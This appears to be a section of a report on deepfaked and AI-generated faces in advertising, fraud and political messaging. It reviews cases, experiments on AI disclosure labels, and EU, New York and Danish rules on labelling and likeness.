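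In one of the best-documented cases, a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force was locked out of her Facebook account in October 2024. According to Reuters articles reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes, the hijacker posted a picture of a fake employment badge with her face on it and announced that she was now certified in cryptocurrency. In later posts, the hijacker claimed that she had grown rich and bought land for a dream home. She repeatedly reported the account to Meta and asked friends to do the same. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline.

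About a month after the hijacking, Mike Lavery, a former army officer who had worked with her, called to say he had lost C$40,000 (about $28,000). At least four other military colleagues lost money. The police traced C$65,000 to Nigeria and had little hope of recovering it.

Lavery said he lowered his guard because he believed he was dealing with "a trusted friend who has a really good reputation". He did not mention her picture. Reuters does not report any use of AI, and the badge needed only a photograph and some simple editing. Most of his trust came from having known her for years and from the fraudster's use of an account that really had been hers. A deepfake video call might have convinced someone more cautious, but the case shows that a fraudster can achieve a lot with a face that is merely consistent with everything else the victim knows.

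### Influencers' faces in a trade war

The largest recent example of borrowed faces is political. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes of real influencers to push divisive content about the trade war between the United States and Canada. Between August 7 and November 4, 2026, the network posted 3,201 videos, which were played 22.1 million times. That period included an election in Quebec and a referendum in Alberta. It also included the US midterm elections, but 84% of the videos were about Canada.

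One victim was Ashley Hetherington, an American who had posted a video about dating as a Christian woman. Someone took its first 21 seconds, looped them forwards and backwards for 200 seconds, gave her a new voice and redrew her mouth, so that she seemed to discuss Canadian job losses and tariffs. The investigators compared the two videos pixel by pixel. Her hair and eyes matched the original closely, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.84, where 1 means identical, but her mouth did not (0.61). Such a comparison gives strong evidence of forgery, but only when somebody can find the original.

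TikTok's automatic label for AI-generated content appeared on 4% of the videos made from real creators' footage, and the network disclosed nothing itself. The most-played story, about a "48-hour ultimatum" from Donald Trump that never happened, received 5.1 million plays, nearly a quarter of the total.

TikTok's software brought the network most of its views. The network had 16,055 TikTok followers in Canada and 14,467 in the United States, and these made up most of its following on the platform. Its videos had about 18 million plays there, so the great majority must have come from people who did not follow the accounts. One person can account for several plays, though, and some people will have watched for only a second or two.

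Steel could not determine what the network was for. Its operators are almost certainly outside North America. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, but this is weak evidence, and nothing else points to a particular country. The network had no visible way to make money, and its videos did not promote a consistent view. Six videos made from one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh used six different scripts. In one he seemed to say that Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that Canada was building a future beyond the United States. The network may have been trying to set people against each other, as Steel suspects, or to gather an audience first and find a use for it later.

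It is also unclear why the operators wanted these particular faces. Schuman was valuable to an advertiser because her followers trusted her, but probably few Canadians looked to Hetherington for news about tariffs. Using a real stranger's footage may have been the easiest way to get natural movements and a believable room. The Jikh videos used the same face with different scripts, so comparing their play counts would show which script attracted more attention. Testing whether his face mattered would require videos with the same script and different faces, and the network's archive may contain some by accident.

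### Faces that companies and parties use openly

In September 2024, 404 Media reported that the terms for Snapchat's My Selfie, a feature that generates pictures of users from their selfies, allowed the company to put a user's generated likeness in advertisements shown only to that user. Snap replied that it was reserving the right to do this in future, that users could switch the option off, and that advertisers had no access to the pictures.

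Terms of service show what a company may do, but they are much weaker evidence than an advertisement somebody has seen. If advertisements featuring the viewer's own face became common, they would work differently from the self-morphs in the laboratory experiments, because viewers would know they were looking at themselves. The Chinese experiment with celebrity videos suggests that some people would enjoy this, but nothing was for sale in that experiment. Meta's automated advertising tools do not put viewers' faces in advertisements. Meta's brief attempt to let people generate pictures from strangers' Instagram accounts suggests that users object more readily when someone else controls the picture.

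Political parties have also used deepfakes openly. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which campaigns for Republican candidates for the US Senate, posted a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The video, which carried a small notice that it was AI-generated, shows him smiling and repeating "Every day gets better for us." Schumer had said these words to a news outlet when discussing his party's strategy, but not on camera. The video invented his expression and the setting, which made a remark about tactics look like pleasure at other people's hardship. Checking only whether a politician said the quoted words will miss this kind of distortion.

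In India's 2024 general election, candidates and parties sent voters more closely tailored messages, in which a digital copy of a politician addressed them by name. The politicians had agreed to the copying, but the messages falsely suggested that they had recorded each one for the person receiving it. The technique closely resembles the one in the WhatsApp trial with a brand's ambassador, where tailored videos got more clicks than generic ones. That result is not a good reason to expect a similar gain in votes, because clicking takes almost no effort, most voters already favour a party, and the meta-analysis of personalised advertising found no persuasive advantage in politics. A voter who learns that her neighbour received the same greeting may also think less of the candidate.

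One clear advantage of private campaign messages is that rivals and journalists do not see them. A candidate who makes conflicting promises to farmers at a rally and shopkeepers across town risks being overheard. If the candidate makes those promises in separate videos, each addressed to a voter by name, someone would have to collect messages from both groups to notice the contradiction.

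## What people say they want, and what labels and laws do

A voter who receives a video addressed to her by name has little reason to compare it with her neighbour's unless she suspects that the two differ. A label could tell her, and many people say in surveys that they want labels. But their answers may not predict how they behave, and the labels that laws now require mostly do not disclose whether a message was tailored to its recipient.

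### Stated preferences and behaviour

Canva, a design software company, surveyed consumers for a 2026 report. According to Creative Collaboration's *nearly every marketer uses AI, but consumers still want the human touch* (2026), 78% preferred human-made advertisements, and 87% said the best advertising requires a human touch. Respondents also wanted protection for their data (53%), disclosure of AI use (52%) and the ability to opt out (37%). The last three figures total 142%, so people could evidently choose more than one answer, and those who did not choose disclosure may not oppose it.

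The 78% survey figure contrasts with the experiment by Meguellati and colleagues, in which people chose AI-made advertisements over human-made ones 59.1% of the time. Both results can be true because survey respondents were asked about a category, while participants in the experiment judged particular advertisements, often without knowing which were AI-made. Participants who recognised an advertisement as AI-made liked it less. The survey may therefore predict people's reactions to a label better than their reactions to a picture.

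EMARKETER's *AI in ads isn’t the problem for most consumers* reports data from March 2025 in which people of all generations who had noticed AI-generated advertisements did not report disliking them more.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. In a survey by Verma, Mourya and Rastogi, people responded more favourably to "artificial media" than to "deepfake", although the technology was the same. Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026), a summary of the survey, reports that younger people, more technically skilled people and men were more open to deepfake advertising. It also reports that most respondents had ethical concerns. The summary does not give the sample size or country, so the survey is of little use for estimating how many people object.

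Surveys and trials also give different results on personalisation. The meta-analysis of personalised advertising found that people noticed intrusion but that it made no significant difference to persuasion. This does not show that they were happy with it. People's resentment is relevant evidence in deciding what advertisers should be allowed to do, even if sales don't fall.

Asking people about AI advertising in general is also a poor substitute for asking about the use of their own faces. A person may accept an invented model but object strongly to a company using her photographs. Many Instagram users objected to such use before Meta withdrew its image feature. Asking people how often they see deepfakes is unreliable because they can count only the fakes they recognise. In the experiments on invented faces, the share recognised ranged from about one in five to more than four in five, so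 two people who had seen the same ten fakes might report two and eight.

People who work in advertising want less disclosure than consumers seem to. Advertiser Perceptions (2026) asked 303 of them in January when it was most important to disclose AI use. Only 17% said every time. The most common answers, at 52% each, were when a law or platform policy requires it and when the topic is sensitive, such as health or politics. Forty percent said when people or voices are AI-generated.

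### What labels change

*Realistic Portrayals of Untrue Information* (Karpinska-Krakowiak and Eisend, 2024) examined whether labels protect people from deepfaked advertisements. Its three studies distinguished between how lifelike an advertisement seems (its "portrayal realism") and how factual people think it is. Consumers recognised deepfakes as synthetic only when clearly told. A simple label saying that someone had altered the original message did not make the deepfake seem less lifelike. An extended label, which also explained what the alteration meant for the advertisement and the consumer, made the deepfake seem less factual but no less lifelike.

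That is arguably what a label should do, since it is meant to correct a belief rather than make the picture less appealing. But some of a face's influence may not depend on belief. A viewer who knows that an actor never praised a perfume can still enjoy looking at him, and in the political experiments, a deepfake damaged a politician even when viewers doubted it. The extended label also takes longer to read, which is a serious drawback in a feed.

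*Examining Consumer Appraisals of Deepfake Advertising and Disclosure* (Whittaker, Mulcahy and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people judged high-quality deepfake advertisements much like the originals. Labels disclosing the deepfake affected people's emotions and their sense of the advertisement's value, which in turn affected their response. Disclosure could make the advertisement more or less effective, depending on whether a label was present and when it appeared.

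Other experiments found a clearer negative effect from labels. Bui (2025), in *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value*, showed 358 people an advertisement for SwiftStride, an invented brand of trainers, with text by ChatGPT and a picture by Stable Diffusion. Those who were told that AI had made the advertisement found it less credible and less valuable, and were less willing to buy. People's attitudes to AI affected how strongly they reacted. Those who were not told were hardly certain that a person had made it, as their average awareness of AI's role was 3.65, compared with 5.61 in the other group, apparently on a seven-point scale. A label may do less harm to an advertisement when viewers already suspect AI than when they are sure a photograph is real.

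Eight studies, some using data from Meta, found that people took a disclosure of AI use as a sign of low effort and assumed that the product was poor too. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports that this lowered the click rate by 2.23 percentage points. That figure must come from a setting where people clicked much more often than they do on ordinary display ads. On Taboola, fewer than 1% of showings led to a click, so the rate could not have fallen that far.

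By contrast, the research company MediaScience found no significant harm from labels on video advertisements, according to TV Technology's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. The company tested 900 people in the United States with four kinds of label: text in the first three seconds, text from the fourth to the sixth second, text throughout, and an icon throughout. Compared with no label, none significantly changed brand choice, brand recognition, brand attitude, memory of the advertisement, liking for it or how well made it seemed.

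This null result rules out large effects better than small ones. If MediaScience divided the 900 people equally among the four labels and the unlabelled version, each group had 180 people, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a d of about 0.3. If half the people who saw no label chose the brand, the study had the same chance of detecting a change of about 15 percentage points in a labelled group. It would probably have missed a fall of five points, which would matter a great deal to an advertiser.

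One explanation for the mixed results is that some labels attract more attention than others. Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, measured where people looked and found that labels drew their eyes early and away from the persuasive content. Labels that described a larger role for AI made the advertisement seem less authentic and less appealing, and showing the label before the advertisement strengthened these effects. If attention does explain the mixed results, some labels may leave an advertisement's appeal unchanged because few viewers take them in.

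Precise labels may do less harm to an advertisement than vague ones. *More Than Saying “It's AI”* (2026) reports four studies in which people rated the creative process as more credible and liked the advertisement more when they thought the advertiser was being open about what AI had done. The benefit was larger when the advertiser seemed to be reacting to outside pressure or signalled that it was complying with regulations. This suggests that people may see a legally required label as routine rather than as a confession.

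Labels on retouched photographs have a longer history. Since 2017 France has required commercial pictures to carry the words "photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) if retouching has made a model's body look thinner or larger, in the hope that viewers would stop comparing themselves with an impossible body. The psychologist Marika Tiggemann and her colleagues have tested such labels repeatedly, mostly on young women, and have generally found that they do not stop the pictures from making viewers less satisfied with their bodies. A viewer can know that a waist has been retouched and still wish hers looked like it, and the label may even draw her attention to it. There is little reason to expect an AI label on an idealised picture of the viewer herself to work better, because she already knows what she looks like.

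### Why an honest advertiser may lose

A label that reduces clicks can also reduce how many people see the advertisement, because platforms use the predicted click rate in their auctions. In the earlier example, an advertiser bid $5 per click, the platform predicted a 2% click rate for the first face, and a rival's advertisement was worth $0.07. Suppose a label cuts clicks by 31.5%, the largest fall that Lee's team reported.

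| Advertisement | Predicted click rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| First face, no label | 2% | $0.10 |
| First face, labelled | 1.37% | $0.0685 |
| Rival, no label | – | $0.07 |
| Rival, labelled | – | $0.048 |

The first face wins without a label but narrowly loses to an unlabelled rival when it has one, so the viewer sees neither the face nor the label. If both advertisers use AI and must say so, the first face wins again. Requiring every advertiser to disclose AI use therefore removes much of the disadvantage of disclosure, though a rival with ordinary photographs would still gain.

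Lost clicks can be a benefit or a harm depending on why people stop clicking, which click data cannot show. They are a benefit when a label makes people realise that a doctor recommending a supplement does not exist. But some people may assume that a company that used AI also makes bad shoes, in which case the label penalises a firm whose shoes may be good. The eight studies behind the 2.23-point figure suggest that this second reaction is common.

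The industry's own rules are meant to limit labels to cases of the first kind. The Interactive Advertising Bureau's framework (IAB, 2026) requires a notice to consumers only where AI could mislead a reasonable person about "authenticity, identity, or representation". Synthetic humans are one of the triggers. But the framework leaves advertisers to judge whether their own pictures are misleading, and they would lose clicks by labelling them.

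### The rules in December 2026

None of the main rules requires an advertiser to tell a viewer that other people saw a different face.

| Rule | Status | What brings it into play | What the viewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Since August 2, 2026 | A realistic picture that AI made or altered | That AI made or altered it |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Since February 2, 2025 | Manipulation by AI that is likely to cause significant harm | Nothing, because the practice is illegal |
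| EU Digital Services Act | Fully since February 17, 2024 | Advertising on online platforms | The main reasons she was shown the advertisement |
| New York, section 396-b | Since June 9, 2026 | An invented performer in an advertisement | That the performer is synthetic |
| US likeness laws | Vary by state | Commercial use of a real person's identity without consent | Nothing |
| Danish likeness bill | Introduced in October 2026 | A realistic digital imitation of a real person without consent | Nothing |

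### Labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 requires companies that provide image generators to put a machine-readable mark in the output, and "deployers", who use AI professionally, to visibly label what the Act calls deep fakes. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that a July amendment gave providers of generators already on the market until December 2 to add the marks, but did not delay the requirement for visible labels.

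The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include people who could plausibly exist, such as a realistic synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product, although a plain reading of the definition might seem to exclude an invented spokeswoman who resembles nobody in particular. The Commission's reading fits the Act's aim of preventing deception, but the guidelines are not binding, and an advertiser could still ask the EU's Court of Justice to reject it.

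The guidelines list "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among edits that can be too minor to need a label, depending on how they affect viewers' sense of what is authentic. A beauty filter on a real person's picture may or may not need a label, although the experiment by Gulati and colleagues suggests that such an edit can make someone seem more trustworthy.

It can also be hard to tell who is responsible. A brand that only commissions an advertisement, and has no control over whether its agency uses AI, is not a deployer. Neither is a platform that only carries the advertisement. If an advertiser gives Meta's software a budget and a product picture, and the software generates the faces, the advertiser is probably the deployer, because the European Commission looks at who decides to use a system and how, not at who has technical control. But that argument gets weaker as the platform automates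 more of the decisions.

The guidelines apply the labelling duty to each output and each viewer, which is their most useful feature for tailored faces. An advertiser with a thousand AI-made versions must label all of them, and the label must appear no later than when each viewer first sees one. A label that appears only after four seconds, like one MediaScience tested, would therefore probably come too late. But the label only has to disclose that AI made or altered the picture, so a viewer can't tell from it whether the software matched the face to her age or blended in her own eyes.

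An advertiser can also tailor ads without triggering the duty in Article 50 by picking a different genuine photograph for each audience. The simple blending used in the early self-morph experiments doesn't need AI, so it may also fall outside Article 50, even though the resulting image shows a person who does not exist.

Article 50 requires anyone who uses AI to sort people into categories from biometric data, such as their faces, to inform them. The guidelines give the example of an exhibition that films visitors to assign them to an age group. A shop screen that guessed a passer-by's age from her face and showed her a model of similar age would need a similar notice, but a social network that chose the model using the age in her profile would not.

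Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The labelling requirement exempts people who post deepfakes for purely personal reasons but covers scammers, who are unlikely to comply.

### Manipulation and sensitive data

A label does not make a manipulative advertisement legal. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. To fall under the ban, the technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

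A self-morph that nobody notices sounds like a subliminal technique, but the other conditions would be much harder to prove. Its effect on trust is probably small at most, so a regulator would struggle to show that it appreciably impaired anyone's judgement. The harm from an advertisement for face cream would also be too small. A casino that used AI to find compulsive gamblers and show each the most tempting face would be a stronger case, mainly because the harm would be greater. The July amendment also banned AI systems designed to generate intimate images of people without their consent, with a grace period that ended on December 2, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

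The Digital Services Act deals with targeting more directly. Article 26 bars online platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, which includes ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 28 bars them from showing children advertisements based on any profiling. A platform that used an adult's recorded ethnicity to choose a model of the same ethnicity would probably break Article 26, but matching the model to the person's age and sex would not.

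Delivery optimisation is harder to classify. Facebook's software may never record a viewer's ethnicity, yet Kaplan and colleagues found that it showed pictures of Black people and pictures of white people to different audiences. It could have learned the pattern from clicks and browsing alone. A regulator could argue that data are still sensitive if they reveal ethnicity indirectly, but would first have to find out which data the software used.

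The same Act entitles viewers to know the main reasons they were shown an advertisement. "You are a woman aged 30 to 45" may be a full and accurate answer, but it doesn't explain why a viewer saw a particular face. Another woman given the same explanation could have seen a different one.

Data protection law is probably a bigger obstacle to self-morphs than any rule on AI. An advertiser needs a legal basis to process an identifiable person's photograph and must tell her about the processing. Asking permission would satisfy the law but remove the secrecy that the technique seems to depend on. In practice, the advertiser might put the information in a privacy policy that she never reads.

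### New York's rule on synthetic performers

New York's governor signed the first American law of this kind on December 11, 2025, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) requires anyone who produces an advertisement to disclose conspicuously that it contains a synthetic performer, if they actually know that it does. Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026) notes that this duty applies whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone. This makes the law simpler to apply than the industry's framework.

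The law covers figures made or modified with generative AI "or a software algorithm", so it includes older blending techniques that the EU's labelling rule may miss. It covers only performers who are "not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A self-morph in which nobody recognises the viewer could count if a still portrait is a "visual performance". A deepfake of a known person, such as the blogger Emily Schuman, would not count, so she would have to rely on likeness laws. The law exempts audio advertisements and the media that carry advertisements.

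The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, but the text has no rule for counting violations when one campaign has many versions. The penalty for a thousand unlabelled faces would be $1,000 if they count as one violation, and almost $5 million ($1,000 + 999 × $5,000) if each counts separately. If a campaign earns $10,000 from its clicks and would lose 31.5% of them with a label, disclosure would cost it $3,150. Under the first method of counting, it would then be cheaper to break the law, even if the campaign were certain to be caught. Individuals apparently cannot sue. McDermott expects the state's attorney general or another agency to enforce the law (*New York's synthetic performer disclosure law*).

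### Laws that protect the person pictured

Likeness laws protect the person whose face someone has used. According to *Explaining right of publicity* (Rijo, 2026), New York has banned the use of a living person's name or picture in advertising without written consent since 1903. The state passed the law after a flour company put Abigail Roberson's portrait on 25,000 posters and the state's highest court rejected her claim. California lets people claim at least $750 and a share of the profits. In 2024, Tennessee extended liability to those who distribute technology mainly meant for copying an identifiable person's voice or likeness without permission.

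These laws give Schuman a claim, but not the followers who might buy a drug because they trusted her. They also don't cover a wholly invented face, because it belongs to no one. In a self-morph, the person pictured is partly the viewer, who might argue that the advertiser used her picture without consent. But she would first have to find out, and a court would have to accept that an unrecognisable blend is still a picture of her.

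Denmark plans to use copyright law to give everyone a similar right. In 2024, after a deepfake of the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, spread widely, the country's political parties agreed not to make deepfakes of each other's members (Hofverberg, 2025). The government's first draft required consent from the person imitated, with protection lasting until 50 years after death. People would enforce the right through the removal procedures of the Digital Services Act, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

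That draft was due to take effect in July 2026 but did not. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that a bill followed in October, with exceptions for satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to seriously dangerous misinformation. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had turned a picture of her into a video without her consent. *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026), a sponsored article by a lawyer dated December 7, discusses a "new deepfake regime" that, on the minister's timetable, would not yet have applied.

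The Danish approach should help people who find a fake of themselves, because they could ask a platform to remove it without first proving that it damaged their reputation. It would help much less with images tailored to and seen by only one person. Nobody else can report such an image, and the viewer has no reason to report a stranger's face that seems pleasant and familiar.

### How often advertisers disclose

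On October 22, 2026, the company Resemble AI published the results of a scan of 37,768 images and videos from advertisements in Meta's public archive, linked to 509 companies. Its software flagged 3,379 of the files (8.9%) as AI-made or AI-altered, according to *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). Only two of the flagged files came with any mention of AI in the advertisement's text. Resemble also checked 971 files for information about their origin and found none.

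Resemble sells the detection software it used, so it benefits if undisclosed AI seems common. The software can also be wrong, and when most files are genuine, even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

| Genuine files wrongly flagged | AI files correctly flagged | Genuine files wrongly flagged, in total | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 3,035 | about 344 | 10% |
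| 5% | about 1,578 | about 1,801 | 53% |

These error rates are invented, but they show that the 8.9% could be much too high. It could also be too low, since Resemble did not check the sound in its main collection. The finding that the text almost never included a disclosure depends less on the error rates. Even in the second row, two disclosures among 1,578 AI files would be about one in 800.

The count still does not show how many advertisers broke the law. Meta does not keep American commercial advertisements in its public archive after they stop running, so Resemble could not tell where most of those in the study had run. The EU does not require labels on pictures generated before August 2, and Resemble collected its files in September, so some may have been too old to need one. Advertisers could also have put a notice in the picture instead of the text. The files most likely to need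 a label are those that look real and show a person. Of the 3,216 flagged files that Resemble classified by content, 70% looked like real photographs or footage and 46% showed a person, so at least 16%, or about 500 files, must have done both.

Better compliance with labelling rules would not by itself show people that an image was tailored to them. Adams argues in *AI Transparency Won’t Build Trust Unless It Solves the Right Problem* that a notice saying only "AI was used" can meet a requirement without telling people what they need to know, which may include how their personal data was used. A notice such as "We chose this face using your age and browsing history" would be more informative and could apply to real photographs as well as generated faces, though it might also reduce clicks more than "made with AI" would.
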